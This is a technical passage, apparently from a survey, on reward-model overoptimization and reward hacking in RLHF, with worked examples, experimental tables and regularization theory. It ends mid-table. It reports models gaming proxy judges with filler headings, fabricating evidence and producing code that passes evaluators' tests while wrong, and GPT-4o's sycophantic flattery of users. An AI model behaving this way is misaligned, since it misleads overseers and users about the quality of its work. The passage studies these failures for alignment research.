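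More training data also raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, though the coefficients followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655.

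A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-$n$ selection for the same gain. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. (A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.)

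The curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports this using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### Why noise is not enough

Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among answers with proxy score $x$, the average true reward is then

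$$x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_T)}{\mathrm{Var}(r_T)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.8 points of true reward. The proxy overstates the gain, but higher scores still mean better answers, so this kind of noise can't make the gold score fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. This resembles the earlier difference between a grader that makes random mistakes and one that always accepts a particular wrong answer. Their explanation is an interpretation of the curves, and they did not test it separately.

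### The gold model is also a proxy

One of their examples shows how far the gold model is from human judgement. A small proxy picks the best of $n$ answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| $n$ | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score shows that the switch from the sponge to the tornado is the proxy's mistake. But the gold model also ranks the last answer, the pothole, above the sponge, which is the usual solution. By the experiment's standard, the pothole is therefore the best of the three answers.

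If training finds an answer that both models overrate, the gold score rises, which counts as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want, and that reward models may resemble one another too closely. Their results show that optimizing against an imperfect copy of a standard can eventually lower the score by that standard, but not when quality as people judge it would start to fall.

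### How much more data can help

The missing trend for data is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random share $p$ of the answers relevant. The developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move by at most a KL divergence of $K$ from a starting policy that ignores reward. The average gain in true reward is then at most

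$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ exists because selecting better answers takes more KL divergence. The best of $n$ random answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average, and choosing it takes a KL divergence of roughly $\log n$. The limit from $M$ exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain nothing about the rest, so the policy can't do better than choosing the best of those $2pM$.

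This limit therefore rises very slowly with more data. With $p=1$, using 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, or 500 times as many, raises it by 37%, from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. The formula also suggests how far to let the policy move, since moving further can't raise the limit once $K$ exceeds about $\log(pM)$.

Aouad and colleagues prove that some choice of comparisons and proxy comes within a constant factor of the limit, even with noisy labels. But with the ideal proxy in their proof, average proxy reward equals average true reward, so true reward levels off and never falls. The theory therefore limits how high true reward can peak but doesn't explain why it declines afterward. It also assumes that a comparison gives no information about similar answers, whereas real reward models generalize.

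In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took up to 8,192 answers from a fixed model and either picked the best one or reweighted the answers by $e^{\lambda r_P}$, which follows the natural-gradient path, without training any policies. For each setting, they fitted several formulas to the peak gold score at ten dataset sizes.

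| Formula fitted | $R^2$, exact labels | $R^2$, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.970–0.992 | 0.947–0.963 |
| $\sqrt M$ | 0.721–0.803 | 0.734–0.775 |

This rules out growth in proportion to $\sqrt M$, but $\log M$ fits almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, $R^2$ under best-of-$n$ selection is 0.990 for $\log M$ and 0.992 for $\sqrt{\log M}$, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fits slightly better. For the larger proxies with exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better. Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit of more data may therefore come from a greater variety of prompts.

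### A more accurate judge can train a worse policy

In the experiments with ArmoRM, a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it trained a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the same in creative writing, with a gold model of 32 billion parameters. The proxies were language models that compared two stories, either giving a verdict directly or writing out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the direct judges reached higher peak gold ratings.

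With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the direct judge peaked at a gold rating of 961. The one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. By that point it was behind a policy trained by an off-the-shelf reasoning judge, which had 542. (These are Elo ratings, computed from pairwise comparisons as in chess.)

Raychev and colleagues used online direct preference optimization, which trains on fresh pairs of the policy's own answers but is not a policy-gradient method. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. A smaller follow-up that used a different reference judge was inconclusive overall.

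### Training on a rubric

A developer can also list the criteria a good answer should meet. In rubric-based training, a language model checks each answer against such a list, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria it marks as met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini as the proxy judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions. Every 20 steps, both judges graded its answers to HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians.

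The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. A three-point drop in one run is weak evidence, but in the same experiment on science questions, the gold score fell by more than 21 points, from 67.5% to about 46%.

When the judges disagreed, the proxy had nearly always accepted a criterion that the gold judge rejected. At step 600 of the medical run, the gold judge marked 48.7% of criteria as met and the proxy 87.7%. The proxy accepted about 95% of the criteria that the gold judge marked as met and 81% of those it marked as unmet, so Youden's index for single criteria was only about 0.14. Many answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" on any prompt.

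As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. They score all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable, and they always test with the full rubric.

| Task | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
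| Medical | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the peaks, but it reduced the later decline. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell by 16.4 points. The remaining decline is plausible because dropping each criterion with probability $f$ multiplies every answer's expected advantage by $1-f$, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so on average the reward still favours the same answers. The random omissions also add noise, most of all for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts, though they offer this as intuition rather than an established mechanism.

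On the medical task, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a lower score late in training than dropping none. A variant that drops similar criteria together did better in the main comparisons. Grouping them this way prevents a near-copy of a dropped criterion from continuing to reward the same behavior.

Nearly every result comes from a single run, and the one repeated setting gives reason for caution. For the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, dropping half the criteria raised the late gold score from 23.2% to 26.2% in one run, but the other run reached only 23.1%. The variant's advantage also reversed between the two pairs of runs. The 8-billion-parameter model's improvement on science questions is large enough to be more convincing.

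### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several reward models and can penalize answers on which they disagree. In the three-answer example, suppose three models score the exploit 1, 1 and 0.6, and all score the correct answer 0.8. If training uses the lowest score, the correct answer scores higher than the exploit. If all three models score the exploit 1, the exploit still scores higher.

Coste and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles help against overoptimization, but Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Helping or Herding?*, concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also require developers to train and run every extra model, as Yang and colleagues note.

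### Updating the reward model during training

Another fix is to retrain the reward model on the policy's current answers. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate how much this would help with fresh human labels. If the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances $d$ add up, splitting a run into $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$. With the invented coefficients $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.20$, four rounds would raise the score at $d=e^2$ from 1.48 to 3.53. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and it must fail at some point because the predicted gain grows without limit as $k$ increases.

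Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model without collecting new labels. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model through a small added module. After each policy update, it trains this module and the scoring layer on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group, treating the first as preferred and the second as rejected. The rest of the reward model stays frozen.

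With RLOO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 30.2% to 38.2%. In the same run, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. On a summarization task with a different model, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

However, these pairs can't correct a mistake that the reward model makes consistently. If it gives an exploit the highest score in a group, the update uses the exploit as the preferred answer and tends to widen the score gap. Updating only the scoring layer on pairs from the model's own scores, without the policy's activations, lowered the win rate on summarization from 75.3% to 66.9%. R2M's better result suggests that the activations carry useful information, but a win rate measured after training doesn't show whether quality peaked earlier in the run.

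### Removing one bias can strengthen another

When developers notice that a reward model favours long answers, they often subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues showed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) that this can shift the problem to other behaviours. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO at three length-penalty strengths, one of them zero, with four runs at each. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

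A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed across the starting policy's answers, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of −0.5, so that shorter answers tend to sound more confident. The reward model adds 0.5 to the score for each unit of length or confidence. With a KL penalty of coefficient 1, the best policy is at $t=1$ on the natural-gradient path. Its average length and confidence differ from the starting policy's by the covariance matrix times the reward weights.

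| Reward per unit of length | Reward per unit of confidence | Change in average length | Change in average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | +0.75 |

The reward for length limits the rise in confidence. Removing that reward doubles the rise, and penalizing length triples it, even though the reward for confidence stays the same.

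A developer who tests the corrected reward model only on a fixed set of answers can miss this effect. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set, no score computed on the set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or lowers true reward. The outcome depends on which answers the policy gives after training on the corrected reward.

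They therefore recommend applying best-of-$n$ selection or training to at least two starting policies, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without strengthening another or lowering true reward. Their training experiment covers only one small policy and one reward model, so it doesn't establish how often substitution happens. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reported that correcting for length did not reduce overoptimization in its experiments and may have made it worse.

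## Human approval as the reward

When people supply the scores, the proxy is their approval. Someone reads an answer and marks it correct or clicks a thumbs-up, and developers train on those ratings, usually through a reward model that predicts them. $V_P$ is the approval rate, and an answer's advantage is its chance of approval minus that rate.

A persuasive wrong answer can gain probability even if people approve it less often than a correct one, because its approval rate only has to exceed the policy's current average. For example, suppose 60% of a model's answers are clumsy mistakes that people approve 30% of the time, 10% are confident mistakes that they approve 60% of the time, and 30% are correct answers that they approve 80% of the time. The average approval rate is 48%, so confident mistakes have an advantage of +0.12, and the natural gradient makes them more common. They become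 less common once the average passes 60%. If people approved confident mistakes more often than correct answers, the confident mistakes would keep becoming more common.

### An experiment with real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with PPO on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). The first was QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In one version, the training reward came from a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments. In the other, it came from a general reward model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

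The second task was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all of them, but the training reward required only the two easiest. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for the full set of tests and 0.63 between two evaluators.

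Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each, during which they could write and run their own tests. Each group evaluated the models' answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved | Extra mistaken approvals per 100 answers |
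|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | about 11 |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | about 8 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | about 14 |

The fourth column shows the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated on questions that both models got wrong. The last column shows half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate, which equals the rise in mistaken approvals if correctness stays the same. By this estimate, essentially all the extra approval in the programming task went to wrong programs. In the first reading set-up, evaluators approved more wrong answers and fewer correct ones.

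Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely increased. A later reanalysis of the general-reward set-up found that it was about 52% before training and 50% after. With 250 questions, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so it does not show that correctness fell. The experiment therefore shows that approval rose without a rise in correctness, which is a weaker result than reward hacking as defined here.

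Wrong answers were harder to catch after training. Before training, faulty programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, and they tended to have fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. The reading model fabricated evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later fabrications more convincing.

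When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, as a control, correctness rose and the false-positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than PPO itself, caused the problem.

### Were the evaluators or the rewards unrepresentative?

Careless evaluators probably don't explain the increase in errors. Wen and colleagues trained 45 freelancers and kept 35, and trained 20 students and kept 10, removing people who were careless or agreed with the model blindly. In the three set-ups, 71%, 76% and 90% of individual evaluators made more errors after the model's training. The students also spent slightly longer on the model's programs after its training than before.

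The time limit matters more, because most people need around 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage and these evaluators had three. Even before training, their error rate on the reading task was above 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. The result therefore applies to hurried approval, and Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators with more time or expertise.

The rewards had a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the reading task and found that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see any of the story. In the reruns, the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

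In a simplified case, neither the model nor the human judge can identify the correct answer. Half of the model's answers are correct whether it writes plainly or persuasively, but the judge approves 50% of plain answers and 70% of persuasive ones. If a fifth of the answers are persuasive at first, the approval rate is 54%, so the advantage is −0.04 for plain answers and +0.16 for persuasive ones. Training makes every answer persuasive, which raises both the approval rate and the false-positive rate to 70%. The success rate stays at 50% because the covariance between approval and correctness is zero.

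Chandna and colleagues repaired the set-up with the general reward model by giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the story information again but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed near 50% and did not fall, so the full stories explain most of the gain. This comparison doesn't support their claim that the missing information was the sole cause of the original reward hacking, because the small fall in accuracy disappeared even with the information still missing.

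Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's mistakes, which make up 28% of its answers, are more convincing than its mistakes before training. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result.

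In a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team replied that truncation is common outside the largest companies. They also said they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check long sources either. However, their evaluators could see the passage, and the 2024 paper mentions neither choice. The reading results are now weak evidence about ordinary training on human preferences. The programming results have held up better, though no one has repeated them without truncation.

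### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI added user approval to the reward for GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The company began releasing the update on 24 April. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

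Within days, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records only the user's first reaction to a flattering answer, and the user may later regret acting on it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

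An extra reward can reverse the order of two answers without changing the original reward. The following example uses invented scores and an added rating with a weight of 1.

| Answer | Primary reward | User rating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

If the two answers are equally common, the candid answer's advantage changes from +0.15 to −0.05. The advantage becomes negative once the rating's weight exceeds 0.75. Below that weight, adding the rating only slows the shift towards candid answers. A developer who tests a small weight, or tests several additions to the reward separately, could therefore miss the problem.

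Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this mistake. OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and thumbs feedback was also part of the new reward. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test. The testers' impressions were a more independent check, although they were subjective and most of their concerns were about tone and style.

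OpenAI has not published the training algorithm, the weights of the reward signals, or what the primary signal measured. The second account describes reinforcement learning only as making higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely, and it gives no before-and-after measurements of sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says each change may have played a part, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the thumbs data. Memory, for example, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

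### When a learned reward favours agreement

Researchers can measure some of this mechanism on public reward models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Its condition is the covariance rule from the three-answer example, applied to agreement instead of success. At first, agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. With stronger optimization, the highest scores count for more, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can reverse an initial decline in agreement.

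It isn't enough to know that annotators usually prefer agreement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average score gap equals the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer. Imagine ten equally likely agreeing answers and one correction. Annotators prefer nine of the agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are

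$$0.9\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}+0.1\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx-0.09,$$

so the reward favours correction on average, even though nine of the ten agreeing answers beat it.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than it had been before reinforcement learning.

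The researchers produced the 128 answers by instructing a model to agree or correct, so they may differ from the answers a policy would give on its own. Because the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, the overall effect of training depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the gaps.

### How much agreement comes from the training data?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three sets of human judgements for a preference for agreement. They measured it as the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

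| Preference data | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (website users) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Many of the preferences for agreement involved valid claims, where agreeing is right, but a reward model might still learn from them that agreement is good in general. The contrast on false moral claims suggests that human approval depends on who gives the ratings, what they see and how researchers ask.

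Sycophancy may be difficult to filter out of the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing more than 70% of a large preference dataset left sycophancy unchanged. That experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), so it doesn't show whether the same would happen with policy-gradient training.

### Sycophancy before and after reinforcement learning

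Reinforcement learning often starts from a model that is already sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open model families at each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, had already produced at least 92% of the sycophancy found after preference training. Preference training, which used DPO or a similar method rather than a policy gradient, raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

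Two of the families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, also had a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table gives their sycophancy scores in percent.

| Model and behaviour | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, abandons a correct answer | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, agrees with the user's opinion | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
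| OLMo 3 7B, social sycophancy | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, abandons a correct answer | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, agrees with the user's opinion | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, social sycophancy | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Social sycophancy here means validating users, avoiding direct guidance or accepting their framing of a problem. The largest increase during reinforcement learning was OLMo's 11.7-point rise in agreement with opinions. Changes in the other five rows were much smaller. Verifiable rewards are supposed to measure correctness rather than approval, so approval does not obviously explain the rise, and Yang, Zehr and colleagues did not identify the cause.

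Other measurements suggest a different split between the effects of pretraining and later training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Base models, which have had no training after pretraining, already shifted towards an answer the prompt attributed to someone. But they largely kept their own answer when a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. Every later version gave up its answer more often than its base model did.

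In Yang, Zehr and colleagues' study, by contrast, all three base models abandoned correct answers more often than their fine-tuned versions. Differences in method may explain the conflicting results. That study used increasingly forceful rebuttals and had a language model judge free-form replies, while Yao and colleagues measured the probabilities of the lettered options. Neither study isolates the effect of a reward for approval.

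Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to isolating it, although they used language models as judges instead of people. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on 20 pairs of rubrics. One rubric in each pair rewarded a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and the other rewarded its opposite. Under the social-harmony rubric, the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

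After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test prompts, compared with 36.93% for those trained to show the opposites and 37.89% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the models trained on the values and those trained on the opposites grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. In all 20 pairs, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than its opposite. The largest gap was 5.98 points, for supportiveness.

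We would expect a steadily growing gap if agreeable answers have a small positive advantage under one rubric and a smaller or negative one under the other. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions.

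## Limiting how far training moves the policy

A developer who can't correct a reward can still limit how much training changes the policy. The usual method is a KL penalty, which subtracts $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy from the reward. Lambert treats it as the core method of regularization in RLHF and observes that other methods often appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next. However, the penalty contains no information about which answers are good, so its guarantees depend on what else the developer knows about the reward model's errors.

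### Where the KL penalty leads

Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy, which is also where training starts. Define

$$\pi_\beta(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r_P(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{r_P(a)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the penalized objective gives

$$V_P-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the unique optimum. It is also the policy at $t=1/\beta$ on the natural-gradient path, so a lower $\beta$ moves the end point of training further along that path.

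The natural gradient still follows this path when we add the penalty. After a total step size of $s$, it reaches $t=(1-e^{-\beta s})/\beta$. It therefore slows down and never passes $1/\beta$. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

In the three-answer example, success peaks at 64% when $\beta$ is about 0.248, but a developer can't determine this value from the proxy rewards. The training log would be the same if the exploit were the only correct answer, and in that case success would keep rising as $\beta$ fell. The developer needs some information about the true reward, such as audit results, to tell the two cases apart.

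Even the best $\beta$ may not give the best policy. From the same starting point, the vanilla gradient without a penalty reached about 95% success before declining. With a penalty and enough training, it converges to $\pi_\beta$, as the natural gradient does, so its final success rate can't exceed 64% for any $\beta$. The policy $\pi_\beta$ has the highest average *proxy* reward of any policy at the same KL divergence, but another policy at that divergence can have a higher success rate. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives this trade-off between reward and KL divergence exactly and finds that best-of-$n$ selection follows it closely.

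### A guarantee based on correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan obtain a guarantee by assuming the developer knows $\rho$, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy. They call a proxy hackable if maximizing it gives a lower average true reward than the starting policy does. The proxy in the three-answer example is hackable because success eventually falls from 25% to zero. But they would not count the policy at $t=10$ as reward hacking, because its success rate, though down from 64% to 40%, is still above the initial 25%.

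They measure movement with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}-1.$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio $\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$ over the new policy's answers, whereas chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If training makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, that answer enters the KL average as 6.9 and the chi-squared average as 1,000. A chi-squared penalty therefore increases much more than a KL penalty when rare answers become common.

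Let $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the starting policy, and $\Delta V_P$ and $\Delta V_T$ the changes in their averages. For a positive $\rho$, Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies* states that

$$\frac{\Delta V_T}{\sigma_T}\ge\frac1\rho\left(\frac{\Delta V_P}{\sigma_P}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\right).$$

To prove this, we rescale the proxy and true rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy, and call them $P$ and $T$. The part of $P$ that is uncorrelated with $T$, $P-\rho T$, has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the policy can raise the average of this part by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Any further rise in the average of $P$ must come from $\rho T$, and dividing by $\rho$ gives the bound.

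In the three-answer example, $\rho=0.83$, $\sigma_P=0.384$ and $\sigma_T=0.433$. The table compares the guaranteed change in success with the actual change, in percentage points.

| Policy | $\chi^2$ | Lower bound | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.8 | +20.0 | +28.7 |
| KL optimum, $\beta=0.25$ | 2.3 | +30.3 | +39.1 |
| KL optimum, $\beta=0.1$ | 6.8 | +14.6 | +15.3 |
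| KL optimum, $\beta=0.05$ | 15.8 | −17.2 | −16.6 |
| Always the exploit | 19.0 | −26.1 | −25.0 |

The bound is close to the actual success rate when the plain wrong answer has almost disappeared. It also rises and falls much as the success rate does, so a developer who knew $\rho$ could use it to choose $\beta$. Along this path, the bound is highest near $\beta=0.21$, where the success rate is between 63% and 64%.

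A developer can also maximize the bound directly, which means maximizing

$$V_P-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_P\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.216, and the best policy gives the correct answer 77% of the time, the exploit 23% of the time, and never the plain wrong answer. That is better than any KL-penalized optimum. But the coefficient still matters, since cutting $\lambda$ to a quarter of this value would lower success to 47%.

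### When the correlation is hard to use

To estimate $\rho$, a developer has to know the true reward of some of the starting policy's answers. Suppose the exploit's starting probability is 0.5% instead of 5%. A developer who checks 100 answers then has a 61% chance of seeing no exploit. In such a sample, the proxy perfectly separates correct answers from wrong ones, so the estimated correlation is 1, the formula gives $\lambda=0$, and the developer would conclude that training needs no restraint.

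A weak correlation also limits what the bound can promise. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain is at most

$$\sigma_T\,\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

With $\rho=0.2$ and $\chi^2=1$, that is about a tenth of a standard deviation.

For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is a single-step problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive, so it can't guarantee any gain. In the construction for correlations up to one half, most of the variation in the proxy comes from a difference between two prompts. That variation raises $\sigma_P$, but the policy can't benefit from it because it doesn't choose its prompts. Maximizing the bound is still safe in these problems, because staying at the starting policy gives a bound of zero.

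To test the method, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. They also ran four multi-step tasks, including one in which the policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty coefficient for each method.

| Training | Language model | Insulin task (thousands) |
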